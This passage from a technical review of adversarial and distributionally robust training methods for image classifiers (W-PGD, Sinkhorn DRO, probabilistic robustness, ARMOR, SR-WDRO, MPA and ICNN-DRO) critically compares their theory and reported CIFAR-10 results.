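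That is awkward because training works through small batches, here of 512 images. How far W-PGD may move one image depends on G and on the shrinking factor, and both depend on all 40,000 training images. Each weight update changes the gradients too, so an exact attack would have to go back to the whole training set every time. The budget version of W-PGD gives each batch its own allowance:

1. Estimate G from a random 10% of the training images.
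2. Compute the same quantity for the batch, G_B, and set the batch's budget to ε · G_B/G.
3. Run 20 steps of W-PGD on the batch alone, using ReDLR.
4. Update the weights with cross-entropy, since ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and gives no gradient for correcting them.

With ε = 8/255, a batch whose G_B is 1.5 times G gets a budget of 12/255, and a batch with a smaller G_B gets less. If the weights stayed fixed and the estimate of G were exact, the squared batch budgets would average ε², so the batches together would stay within the overall limit.

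Bai and colleagues used this method to fine-tune five RobustBench networks that already resisted fixed-ball attacks. They first disturbed each network slightly by adding noise to all its weights or resetting its last layer, then trained it for up to 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 images alone. The table shows their best result for each network. Both attacks used 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Extra data in original training | Clean | Fixed ball, PGD | p = 2, W-PGD |
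|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | none | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal | real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Zekai Wang | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

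Accuracy at p = 2 rose for every network, by 1 to 10 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4. The two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 also improved against the fixed ball, while the other three got worse against it. Gowal's network gained one point at p = 2 but lost at least three on each of the other two measures. Bai and colleagues link these losses to fine-tuning on far fewer images than the networks had originally seen. They suggest training from scratch against both attackers at once, but left that for later because of the computation required.

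The results depended a good deal on the settings. Four runs that updated all the layers of the TRADES network ended with accuracies between 45.20% and 50.53% at p = 2. Retraining only the last layer lowered the network's accuracy under both attacks.

The gains at p = 2 are uncertain because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Before fine-tuning, Cui's network had 53.16% accuracy in this test but 35.17% under WDA, and neither paper reports WDA results for the fine-tuned networks. Those networks may have become harder for W-PGD to attack without a matching increase in their margins. The fixed-ball gains of two to three points are also uncertain. The original TRADES network has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points below the PGD figure, and Bai and colleagues did not run AutoAttack after fine-tuning. Another 20 epochs of ordinary TRADES would be a useful control.

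### Could a real attacker pool a budget?

Bai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both the network and the data distribution perfectly. Such an attacker doesn't need to see all the images in advance, because it can calculate the cutoff once and then alter each incoming image whose margin is below it.

It is harder to say what real limit an average could represent. Pooling makes little sense if the budget stands for what a person would notice, because leaving nine images untouched does not make a 15/255 change to another image less visible. An attacker who can change one image by 15/255 without being noticed can usually do the same to all of them, so a fixed ball of 15/255 would describe that attacker better.

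Pooling is more plausible when the limit applies to the total. An attacker might have a fixed amount of effort to divide among the images, or face a monitor that checks only whether incoming images as a whole have drifted from a reference set. If such a monitor limited the mean squared change, an attacker who supplied one image in ten could move each by 3.16ε, because other people's unaltered images would keep the average down. Even then, the model allows strange attacks. Two CIFAR-10 images can differ by at most 1 in L-infinity, so at p = 1 and 8/255 the attacker could replace 313 of the 10,000 test images with any pictures, while the labels stayed the same.

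An average limit fits better when there is no attacker and the worry is that the data in use will differ from the test data, a connection Bai and colleagues make. A population shift may change some images by more than a per-image limit would allow, though a natural shift is unlikely to affect mainly the images nearest the decision boundary.

The low accuracies at p = 2 and p = 1 also reflect some errors that people might make too. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even a perturbation of 8/255 can change what an image shows. WDA moves some images considerably further, and Le and colleagues count every changed prediction as an error.

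## Softening the worst case with entropy and divergence terms

WRM, UDR and W-PGD each turn a training image into one altered image. Other methods train on a distribution of perturbations that gives more weight to the more harmful ones. They replace the hard search for a maximum in each training step with an average over random perturbations, which is easier to compute. However, a very harmful perturbation may have little effect on the average if it is rare, and an attacker needs only one. Related methods keep the search for the worst perturbation and apply the same kind of weighting to the training images.

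### The soft maximum

The usual way to weight perturbations by their harm is the soft maximum:

(1/β) · log( average of exp(β · loss) )

The average is over perturbations drawn at random, usually uniformly from the ball. Suppose two equally likely perturbations have losses 0 and 2. At β = 1, the exponentials are 1 and 7.39. Their average is 4.19, and its logarithm is 1.43, which lies between the mean loss of 1 and the maximum of 2. The soft maximum approaches the mean as β falls to zero and approaches the maximum as β grows. At β = 10, it is 1.93.

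The result also depends on how common the worst perturbation is. If only one perturbation in a million has a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0, the soft maximum is 0.62 at β = 10 and almost zero at β = 1.

In an image with thousands of pixel values, the worst perturbations are far rarer than that. Suppose the loss around a CIFAR-10 image is linear, all 3,072 entries of its gradient have the same size, and the worst perturbation in an L-infinity ball raises the loss by 2. A random perturbation typically changes the loss by only about 0.02, because the effects of its entries mostly cancel. At β = 1 the soft maximum exceeds the unperturbed loss by 0.0002, and β must be about 6,600 for the difference to reach 1. Such values are hard to use because the gradient of the soft maximum becomes unstable at large β when training deep networks, as Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) point out in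 *Probabilistically Robust Learning*.

### A divergence penalty inside the ball

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, derive the soft maximum from a penalised attacker. The attacker keeps the usual ball but chooses a distribution Q over it instead of a single point, and maximises

average loss under Q − η · D(Q, U)

U is the uniform distribution on the ball. D is a divergence, which is zero when Q equals U and grows as Q concentrates on fewer points. The multiplier η sets how heavily this concentration is penalized. With the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the penalty for putting all the weight on one point of the ball is infinite, so the attacker always spreads the weight.

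Under the KL penalty, the attacker's best Q gives each perturbation a weight proportional to exp(loss/η), and the attacker's net payoff is the soft maximum with β = 1/η. In the two-perturbation example with η = 1, the weights are 12% and 88%. The average loss is then 1.76 and the penalty is 0.33, so the net payoff is 1.43.

Other divergences weight the perturbations differently. A quadratic divergence gives no weight to perturbations whose loss is below a threshold, and it is more numerically stable when η is small. In the example, it puts all the weight on the worse perturbation, which gives a net payoff of 1.5. Wang and colleagues recommend either the KL or the quadratic version. Both approach the fixed-ball loss as η falls to zero.

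The training algorithm never computes a gradient with respect to the image:

1. Draw a training image and several random points from the ball around it.
2. Compute the loss at each point and weight the points, with the KL penalty in proportion to exp(loss/η).
3. Update the network using the weighted average of the gradients at those points.

With few points, the estimated soft maximum is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave. Doubling the number of points roughly halves this bias but also doubles the computation. Wang and colleagues therefore draw the number of points at random, with small numbers most likely. When a large number comes up, the algorithm scales up the correction from the extra points to compensate for how rarely this happens. The result has the same expected value as an estimate that always uses the maximum number of points. In their image experiments, the maximum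 was 128 and the average was about four.

For smooth losses, training with the KL penalty provably comes close to a stationary point at any radius, whereas WRM's guarantee requires a penalty high enough to keep perturbations small. The proof for the KL penalty assumes that the loss is bounded, which cross-entropy is not.

### From gradient norm to gradient variance

When the radius ε and the penalty weight η are both small, the penalised attack amounts to adding one term to the ordinary training loss, and the ratio of ε to η determines which term. The table gives the KL version, where g is the loss gradient at an image and b is a random point in the unit ball.

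| Ratio ε/η | Added term, averaged over the images |
|---|---|
| grows without limit | ε times the dual norm of g |
| approaches a constant | ε times a soft maximum of g·b |
| shrinks to zero | ε²/(2η) times the variance of g·b |

When the divergence term has very little weight, the attacker's distribution Q concentrates on the worst point, as in the fixed-ball threat model. If the term has enough weight to dominate, Q stays close to uniform and training penalises how much the loss varies across the ball.

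For an L2 ball in d dimensions, the variance of g·b is the squared norm of g divided by d + 2. The added term is therefore proportional to the squared gradient norm, as it is with WRM's distance penalty, and it likewise does less to flatten the loss as training proceeds. Because d is large for images, the term is very small unless η is also small.

Wang and colleagues tested the KL version with ε = 0.45 and η = 0.9 on MNIST and two data sets in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters). The attacks were 15-step PGD and uniform random noise, each in L2 and L-infinity. Models trained with their method made fewer errors than models trained normally or with one-step or iterated gradient attacks, especially under large perturbations. They report these results only as curves and did not test on CIFAR-10 or with AutoAttack.

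The advantage under PGD is surprising, because a few random points cover so little of the ball. In the linear CIFAR-10 example, the best of 128 random points would typically raise the loss by about 0.05, whereas the worst perturbation raises it by 2. The algorithm cannot give weight to points it never draws, whatever the values of β and η. Wang and colleagues suggest that gradient attacks do badly at large radii because they rely on a linear approximation, but iterated attacks recompute the gradient at every step. The method may not work on larger images.

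Sampling is better suited to problems with few dimensions, such as the cart-and-pole task, which was also used to test WRM and whose state is described by four numbers. With a pole twice as heavy, a controller trained on softened perturbations scored 394 on average, compared with 188 for one trained without perturbations.

### Sinkhorn DRO

An entropy term can also soften WRM's distance penalty, which has no ball. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance:

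min over couplings M of [ average of c(z, z′) + κ · H(M) ]

As before, a coupling is a plan for moving one distribution onto another, and c is the cost of each move. H is the relative entropy of the plan, measured against a reference plan that spreads the weight from every starting point in the same way. With κ = 0, the definition reduces to the Wasserstein distance. With a positive κ and a continuous reference, the entropy term is infinite if the plan sends an image to a single point, so the attacker has to spread the image over a cloud of points.

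In WRM, duality reduces the attack to maximising ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀) for each image z₀. Here the same argument leads to a soft maximum of the loss. If c is the squared L2 distance, this soft maximum has β = 1/(γκ) and is taken over Gaussian noise centred on the image, with variance κ/2 for each pixel value. Training needs only random samples from that noise, so the penalised loss doesn't have to have a single peak. Wang and colleagues prove the duality for very general losses and costs, but their result doesn't cover the fixed ball because its cost is infinite outside the radius. They therefore derived that case separately in their 2024 paper.

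They also argue that the softened worst case is more plausible. With a finite training set, the worst distribution in Wasserstein DRO typically consists of isolated points, whereas real data often vary continuously. This is a good argument for natural variation or measurement error, but it is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows the network can send the single worst image and has no reason to sample from a distribution.

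The first Sinkhorn algorithms work on the dual problem. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes that analyses of these algorithms often assume a bounded loss and that the algorithms produce the worst-case distribution only indirectly. The newer algorithms sample from that distribution while training the model, so users can also inspect the samples or use them as stress tests.

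### Correct answers on most perturbations

The parameter β has no direct meaning for robustness, so it is hard to choose a value. Robey and colleagues replace it with a tolerance q. An image counts as an error only if the network misclassifies more than a fraction q of the perturbations in its ball. At q = 1%, the network must classify at least 99% of them correctly.

To train for this, they minimise the average loss over the worst fraction q of perturbations, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts a threshold until about a fraction q of the losses exceed it, and updates the network using only those losses. Wang and colleagues' framework gives the same average when the penalty is zero for densities up to 1/q times the uniform density and infinite above that.

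A small tolerance makes the task far easier. For two classes of normally distributed data, Robey and colleagues derive the best linear classifier under a tolerance q in an L2 ball and show that it matches the fully robust classifier at some smaller radius. In 3,072 dimensions, a tolerance of 1% shrinks that radius to about 4% of the original, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre. They also prove that the loss of accuracy vanishes as the dimension grows for any fixed positive tolerance, but not for full robustness.

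The CIFAR-10 results show the same contrast. The table includes a baseline trained with the soft maximum, for which Robey and colleagues chose β by cross-validation. All perturbations have an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack | Images robust to 99% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Soft maximum | 93.19% | 89.95% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
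| PGD training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Random noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 3 points and PGD lowers it by 93, so harmful perturbations exist around nearly every image but are rare. Probabilistic training keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and raises accuracy under noise to almost the same level, but it gives no useful protection against PGD. The soft maximum retains a little robustness, but far less than PGD training. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, the probabilistic network had 26.03% accuracy under PGD, compared with 94.45% for the PGD-trained network.

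Lowering the tolerance raised accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy. But the algorithm still searches by random sampling, so a smaller tolerance requires more samples to find the perturbations that matter. Probabilistic robustness suits a system that faces sensor noise or other random faults, but an attacker who can follow gradients will target the 1% of perturbations that the training did not cover.

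### Moving and reweighting the training images

*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* applies the soft maximum to the other average in adversarial training, the one over images. Its method, ARMOR, lets the attacker first shift weight among the training images and then move them. The *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* paper measures the total change from the data distribution P to an altered distribution Q as

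min over R of [ D(R, P) + C(R, Q) ]

R is the reweighted data set, D penalizes the reweighting, and C is the transport cost of moving R to Q. Bai and colleagues' shared-budget attacker can only move images.

With the KL divergence and a total budget ρ, training minimises

λρ + λ · log( average over images of exp(φ/λ) )

where φ is the penalised worst-case loss for an image, as in WRM, and λ is a multiplier that the algorithm learns. The second term is a soft maximum over images with β = 1/λ. Over perturbations, a soft maximum replaces a maximum and weakens the attacker. Over images, it replaces a mean and makes the attacker stronger. If two images have penalised losses of 0 and 2 and λ = 1, their weights in the update change from 50% each to 12% and 88%.

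The paper also tries α-divergences, which give zero weight to images whose loss is below a threshold. The threshold moves during training, so an image whose weight falls to zero can regain weight later. Either way, the method finds adversarial examples by gradient steps as usual and learns at most two extra numbers.

The tests ran AutoAttack and 200-step PGD against ResNet-18 networks. The table shows accuracy without and with ARMOR's reweighting. The radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

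| Base method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 81.7% → 80.3% | 48.4% → 48.6% | 73.5% → 70.5% | 41.9% → 43.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% → 80.8% | 49.1% → 51.8% | 68.1% → 67.1% | 46.7% → 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% → 81.0% | 48.2% → 50.6% | 68.1% → 65.5% | 44.8% → 50.2% |

The most promising result is for TRADES on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.7 points with no loss of clean accuracy. However, the TRADES and MART baselines were copied from results published by Bui and colleagues, and the rerun of UDR differed from its published AutoAttack accuracy by 3.6 points. Gains of two or three points over these baselines could therefore come from differences between training runs.

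In an ablation on MNIST, gradually switching off the reweighting markedly reduced both clean and robust accuracy, which is more direct evidence that the weights matter.

### Robust overfitting and SR-WDRO

Liu and colleagues use reweighting for a different purpose, to reduce robust overfitting. This is when robust accuracy on test images falls late in training, even though the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Leslie Rice and colleagues had earlier found that the usual remedies for overfitting, such as regularisation and data augmentation, did no better than stopping training early.

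Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the population it came from. A Wasserstein budget accounts for an attacker's changes to the images but not for an unrepresentative sample. Their method, statistically robust WDRO (SR-WDRO), therefore lets the attacker move the images within a Wasserstein distance ε and then reweight them within a KL divergence of 0.1.

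Each training step runs UDR's attack on a batch, solves a small convex problem for the weights that make the batch's loss highest, and updates the network with those weights. With two images in a batch, a divergence limit of 0.1 lets the harder one's weight rise from 50% to 71%. The divergence is taken in the direction that becomes infinite if any weight is zero, so every image keeps some influence, unlike with ARMOR's α-divergences.

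The theory guarantees that, with high probability, the loss under attack on new data is at most the training loss computed with a slightly larger ε. That probability is high enough to be useful only if the number of small balls needed to cover the space of images is well below the number of training images. Liu and colleagues argue that natural images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional cube with cubes half as wide takes 2²⁶ cubes, or about 67 million, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The guarantee therefore motivates the method but does not certify a real network.

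The experiments used ten-step PGD, 200-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives averages over three runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It includes HR, a 2023 method by Amine Bennouna and colleagues that combines a similar reweighting with fixed-ball training.

| Training | Clean | Best, ten-step PGD | Final, ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 41.62% |
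| UDR | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 42.81% |
| HR | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% | 41.99% |
| SR-WDRO | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 44.06% |

SR-WDRO cut the drop between best and final accuracy from 7.75 points to 3.36. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.4 points higher than PGD training's, and its clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. The AutoAttack figures appear to come from the final networks. SR-WDRO also did better on both measures than PGD training with a larger fixed ball of 10/255, which reached 43.17% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 82.32% clean accuracy. Each epoch took about 12.7% longer than with PGD training. Nearly all of the extra time came from UDR's attack, and the reweighting added less than 1%.

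These gains appear only when models are trained to the end. Plain PGD training, stopped at its peak, had 52.91% accuracy under ten-step PGD, which is higher than SR-WDRO's accuracy at either its peak or the end of training. PGD training also had the higher peak on CIFAR-100 (29.37% against 28.95%) and on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 (55.64% against 53.87%). A developer who can hold back some images to choose the stopping point would get more robustness from PGD training, at least under this attack. A larger reweighting budget reduces overfitting further, but doubling it to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%.

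## Training against a strong penalised attacker with transport maps

Sinkhorn DRO replaces WRM's search with random sampling, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keep the search and try to make it work when the penalised loss has many peaks. They treat the attack on a set of images as one transport map, a rule that assigns an adversarial point to every image. The best map has a geometric property that separate searches for each image can violate, and they propose two training methods that enforce it. Both methods beat a fixed ball on CIFAR-10, but it is doubtful that the geometry explains this gain.

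### Why a useful penalty leaves many peaks

As in WRM, the attacker maximises ℓ(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖² for each image z₀, with λ in place of γ. For a deep network, this objective is guaranteed to have a single peak only when λ is so high that the attacker barely moves the images. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore study lower values of λ, at which gradient ascent from z₀ may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. They call WRM's search at these values particle ascent (PA).

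They also bound how much a poor search harms training. The attacker's error is the difference between the highest possible average of the penalised loss and the average the attacker reached. After H updates, the worst-case loss of the averaged weights exceeds the best achievable value by at most a term proportional to 1/√H plus the attacker's average error. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second. The proof assumes the loss is convex in the weights, which holds for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

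### Crossed assignments and the Monge gap

If two images have the same label, their penalised losses differ only in the image from which the attacker measures distance, so a good adversarial point for one image is a candidate for the other.

Suppose the attacker moves image A to point a and image B to point b. Swapping the two destinations leaves the total loss unchanged, because the network still receives the same two points. If the swap shortens the total squared distance, the original attack wasted distance. The best attack cannot contain such a swap, or a longer chain of exchanges among several images that saves distance. A map T with this property is cyclically monotone. For any group of images z₁ to z_k and any reordering σ of their destinations,

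sum of ‖T(zᵢ) − zᵢ‖² ≤ sum of ‖T(z_σ(i)) − zᵢ‖²

For points on a line, this means that the map keeps them in order.

Uscidda and Cuturi (2023), in *The Monge Gap*, introduced a measure of the wasted distance. The Monge gap is the average squared distance that a map moves the data, minus the lowest average that would take the same data to the same set of destinations. It is zero exactly when the map is cyclically monotone on the data. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that

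attacker's error ≥ λ × Monge gap

The proof reassigns the destinations to minimise the average penalty. This keeps the average loss the same and lowers the average penalty by λ times the Monge gap, and the improved attack still cannot beat the best one. A small gap does not guarantee a strong attack. For example, a map that leaves every image unchanged has a gap of zero but is useless as an attack.

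### An example with two points and two hills

In the paper's example, the loss over a plane has two hills, one 200 high and centred at (6, 2) and the other 500 high and centred at (−6, −2). Both are eight times as wide horizontally as vertically. The attacker starts from the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with λ = 3.

PA moves each point vertically towards the nearer hill and then along it. Point 1 starts on the left and ends at (2.17, 1.98) on the low hill, while point 2 starts on the right and ends at (−3.96, −2.00) on the high one. The squared distances add up to 36.6, and swapping the destinations would reduce the sum to 28.0. Averaged over the two points, the Monge gap is 4.3, so the attacker's error is at least 3 × 4.3, or about 13.

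| Attack | Penalised loss, point 1 | Penalised loss, point 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 126 | 392 | 259 |
| PA with destinations swapped | 415 | 128 | 272 |
| Both points on the high hill | 419 | 392 | 405 |

The true error is about 147, and the bound is less than a tenth of that. Swapping the points still leaves one on the low hill, and the attacker does much better by sending both to the high one.

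Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues then build a training problem around the example, with a single weight θ between 0 and 1. They subtract a constant from the loss so that the gradient for θ is zero at the two positions PA reaches. Training with PA therefore stays at its starting value of θ = 1, although a lower value would be better. If both points are on the high hill instead, the gradient is positive and θ falls. Because they chose the constant to produce this result, the example proves that a poor search can stall training, but not that it often does.

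### Multi-start particle ascent

Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) lets the images in a batch use each other's adversarial points:

1. Draw a batch of B images and put the unaltered images in a pool.
2. For each image, choose the point in the pool with the highest penalised loss, measuring distance from that image. Several images may choose the same point.
3. Take K steps of gradient ascent from each chosen point, and replace the pool with the results.
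4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for R rounds.
5. Choose from the pool once more, then update the network on the chosen points.

In the two-hill example, the loss is 34 at point 1's starting position and 86 at point 2's. Moving point 1 to point 2's starting position incurs a penalty of 24, which leaves 62. Since 62 is more than 34, point 1 begins its ascent from there, and both points climb the high hill.

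After the final choice, switching to another image's point would not improve any image's penalised objective. This condition makes the map cyclically monotone on the batch, but it is stronger than cyclical monotonicity because it also takes the loss into account. In one dimension, PA with small enough steps is always cyclically monotone, yet MPA did better than PA in a one-dimensional least-squares experiment. The extra starting points can therefore help even when there are no crossed assignments to fix.

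The theory offers several guarantees, each with conditions:

- If the step size is below 2/(L + 2λ), where L limits how fast the loss gradient changes, no step lowers any image's penalised loss.
- If gradient ascent runs to convergence in every round, the pool stops changing after finitely many rounds. This also requires the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that sigmoid and softplus units satisfy and ReLUs do not.
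- For any λ above zero, a large enough batch brings the attacker's error below any chosen tolerance with high probability. The loss must be smooth, and the images must come from a distribution with positive density everywhere.

The last guarantee removes WRM's condition on the penalty, but its proof requires a batch so large that almost every image's best adversarial point lies close to some other unaltered image. In m dimensions, the required batch size grows as the tolerance to the power −m/2. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, halving the tolerance multiplies the batch size by 2¹⁵³⁶. The guarantee could be useful in two or three dimensions, but it has no practical use for images.

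With an ordinary batch, MPA can do worse than PA, because the first choice from the pool may move an image away from a better peak nearby. Running gradient ascent before the first choice would prevent this but lose the guarantee for large batches. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried both orders and found that choosing first gave the smaller error.

### What happens to the label

An image that takes over another image's adversarial point should keep its own label, and the image experiments with MPA hold labels fixed. Suppose a bird image takes over a point that the attacker found for a deer. If the label "deer" comes with the point, the move is ruled out, because Sinha and colleagues assign infinite transport cost to label changes. If the bird image keeps its label, the loss at that point changes, because it is now computed for the label "bird". The paper does not explain which rule MPA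 follows when labels differ.

MPA could legitimately recompute the loss of every candidate under the image's own label, but the argument about wasted distance would then fail, because a swap between classes changes the total loss. For example, a bird lies at −0.1 and a deer at 0.1 on a line, with the decision boundary at 0 and λ = 4. Both losses have slope 2, with the bird's rising to the right and the deer's to the left. The best attack moves each image by 0.25, so they cross, with the bird ending at 0.15 and the deer at −0.15. The Monge gap is 0.0625 − 0.0025 = 0.06, so the bound would put the attacker's error at 0.24 or more, but the error is zero. Swapping the destinations would save distance but leave both images on the correct side of the boundary. With fixed labels, the best attack has to be cyclically monotone only within each class.

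Letting images of different classes share a point also creates contradictory training data. If two differently labelled images can reach the same point, no classifier can get both right. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use this fact in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* to find the lowest error any classifier can achieve. For two equally common classes, they match as many such pairs as possible, and the lowest error is half the fraction of images matched. If MPA gave the same picture to a bird and a deer, it would train the network to give two answers to one input. Allowing exchanges only within a class would avoid both problems and leave each image about 26 candidates in a batch of 256.

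On CIFAR-10 the conflict should rarely arise, because the images are too far apart. The smallest L2 distance between differently labelled images in the sample of 10,000 mentioned earlier was 3.61. If the attacker moves a deer by 0.5, it is still at least 3.11 from any bird in that sample. At λ = 30, the value used in the CIFAR-10 experiment, moving a bird to that point would incur a penalty of at least 30 × 3.11², or about 290. No realistic rise in cross-entropy would offset that. Images of the same class can be closer together, but an exchange would benefit the attacker only between near-duplicates.

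The same distances make crossed assignments unlikely. If the attacker moves every image by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, each image is closer to its own destination than to any other image's. Exchanging destinations then cannot reduce the total distance, so the Monge gap is zero. Ordinary PA should therefore already be cyclically monotone on CIFAR-10, apart from near-duplicates, and MPA's exchanges should almost never change anything.

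### Maps built from convex networks

MPA defines adversarial points only for the images in the current batch. The other method, ICNN-DRO, trains a second network that can perturb any image. The method uses a theorem that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when its value at each point is the gradient of a convex function there, or a subgradient where the function has a kink. On a line, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so such a map keeps points in order. The function ½‖z‖² has gradient z, so its gradient map leaves every image unchanged.

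An input-convex neural network (ICNN) outputs a single number that is a convex function of its input. The weights between its hidden layers must be positive, and its activation functions must be convex and never decreasing. Direct connections from the image to each layer can have weights of either sign. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues add a quadratic term to the last layer and obtain the map T by differentiating the output with respect to the image. Training alternates between the two networks:

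1. Draw a batch of images.
2. Adjust the ICNN's weights by K gradient steps to raise the average of ℓ(T(z₀)) − λ‖T(z₀) − z₀‖².
3. Pass the batch through T and update the classifier on the results.

The ICNN keeps its weights from one batch to the next, so the attacker does not have to be trained anew for every image. Every setting of the weights gives a cyclically monotone map, and ICNNs can approximate any Lipschitz convex function on a bounded region. These two properties do not guarantee that training will find a strong attack.

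Uscidda and Cuturi had earlier questioned the use of ICNNs for learning transport maps. The usual justification is Brenier's theorem, under which the map that moves one distribution onto another with the least average squared distance is the gradient of a convex function. The theorem requires the first distribution to have a density, which a finite sample lacks. They also found ICNNs hard to initialise and constrain. They instead trained an unconstrained network with the Monge gap as a penalty, and it outperformed ICNNs on synthetic and single-cell data.

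Marco Cuturi is an author of both papers, and the later one addresses some of these objections. Its proof of cyclical monotonicity holds for finite samples. The ICNN is initialised close to the identity map, and its weights are scaled to account for their being positive. The experiments include an unconstrained network as the attacker, but not one with a Monge-gap penalty, which would show whether the convex architecture is necessary.

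The quadratic term produces much of the attack. It adds AᵀAz to the map, where A is a matrix of limited rank, so this part of the attack multiplies every image by the same matrix. When A had rank 1 or 2, the hidden layers' contribution was only 7% to 9% as large as the quadratic term's. With four hidden layers of 64 units, raising the rank from 16 to 512 increased the trained classifier's accuracy under PGD from 47.56% to 58.11%. Training against a much larger ICNN, also with rank 512, gave an accuracy of 58.46%.

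A map close to a fixed matrix multiplication differs greatly from a separate search for each image. It is also more restricted than the theory requires, unless it takes the label as input, which the paper does not specify. In the bird and deer example, no single cyclically monotone map of the images alone can move the two past each other.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Each method started from a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and trained it for another 50. The penalised methods used λ = 30, and the fixed-ball attacker used PGD with an L2 radius of 0.5. AutoAttack tested all the networks at that radius. The last two columns give the average accuracy on images with common corruptions (such as noise and blur) and the reported runtime.

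| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Corrupted images | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 0.20% | 81.92% | not given |
| Fixed ball | 90.05% | 50.26% | 79.89% | 659 s |
| PA, the basic penalty | 90.08% | 48.86% | 79.20% | 1,320 s |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 49.61% | 79.41% | 6,241 s |
| WFR, a related sampling method | 91.03% | 50.37% | 81.10% | 6,396 s |
| Unconstrained network map | 89.46% | 44.27% | 77.26% | 11,051 s |
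| MPA | 91.39% | 54.47% | 83.23% | 3,612 s |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.77% | 4,037 s |

Under AutoAttack, MPA beat the fixed ball by 4.2 points and ICNN-DRO beat it by 7.5. Both also had higher clean accuracy. Lowering λ from 60 to 30 in five stages raised ICNN-DRO's accuracy further, to 58.92% under AutoAttack and 91.48% on clean images. These gains over the table's baselines are large, but the fixed-ball score is far below the 75.78% average of the published networks that Bai and colleagues tested at this radius. The table doesn't show how much the results varied across training runs.

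Under AutoAttack, training with the basic penalty scored 1.4 points lower than training with the fixed ball, with almost the same clean accuracy and twice the runtime. Both attackers took 20 steps and used the same rule for choosing the step size, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the penalty with the fixed ball. However, it covers only one value of λ, and the paper does not report how far PA moved the images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, moving an image by 0.5 incurs a penalty of 7.5 at λ = 30. The move is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by at least 7.5, which would put the probability of the correct class below about 0.06%. PA probably moved most images less than the fixed-ball attacker did, so λ = 30 may not produce the strong attacker assumed in the theory.

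MPA's lead over PA is harder to explain, since the exchanges between images should almost never happen. MPA took 30 ascent steps to PA's 20 and used constant step sizes of 0.1 and then 0.05. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tuned the step size for every method, but they do not report a run of MPA with only the exchanges switched off. Both of MPA's step sizes also exceed the theoretical maximum, which is 0.033 at λ = 30. In the published update, the penalty alone would multiply an existing perturbation by −5 in a step of size 0.1, so the code presumably rescales the gradient.

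The paper cites the estimated Monge gaps as support for its theory because the two most robust networks had the smallest gaps. The estimates were 0.0000001 for ICNN-DRO, 0.0005 for MPA and 0.0008 for both PA and the fixed ball. PA's gap multiplied by λ implies an error of at least 0.024 in the penalised loss, which is too small to explain much. The estimates come from a Sinkhorn approximation that, according to the paper, can only overstate the gap. WFR's gap was seven times PA's, yet WFR was more robust. A more direct test would attack one fixed network with every method and compare the penalised losses, but the paper does not report this for CIFAR-10.

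A separate experiment tested whether the ICNN's perturbations work against other networks. One ResNet-18 misclassified 2,336 of the 9,085 images perturbed by an ICNN trained against it. Four other ResNet-18s misclassified 82% to 91% of those 2,336 images, and four vision transformers misclassified 73% to 81%. The perturbations therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that the networks share, though the counts include some images that the networks would have misclassified without an attack.

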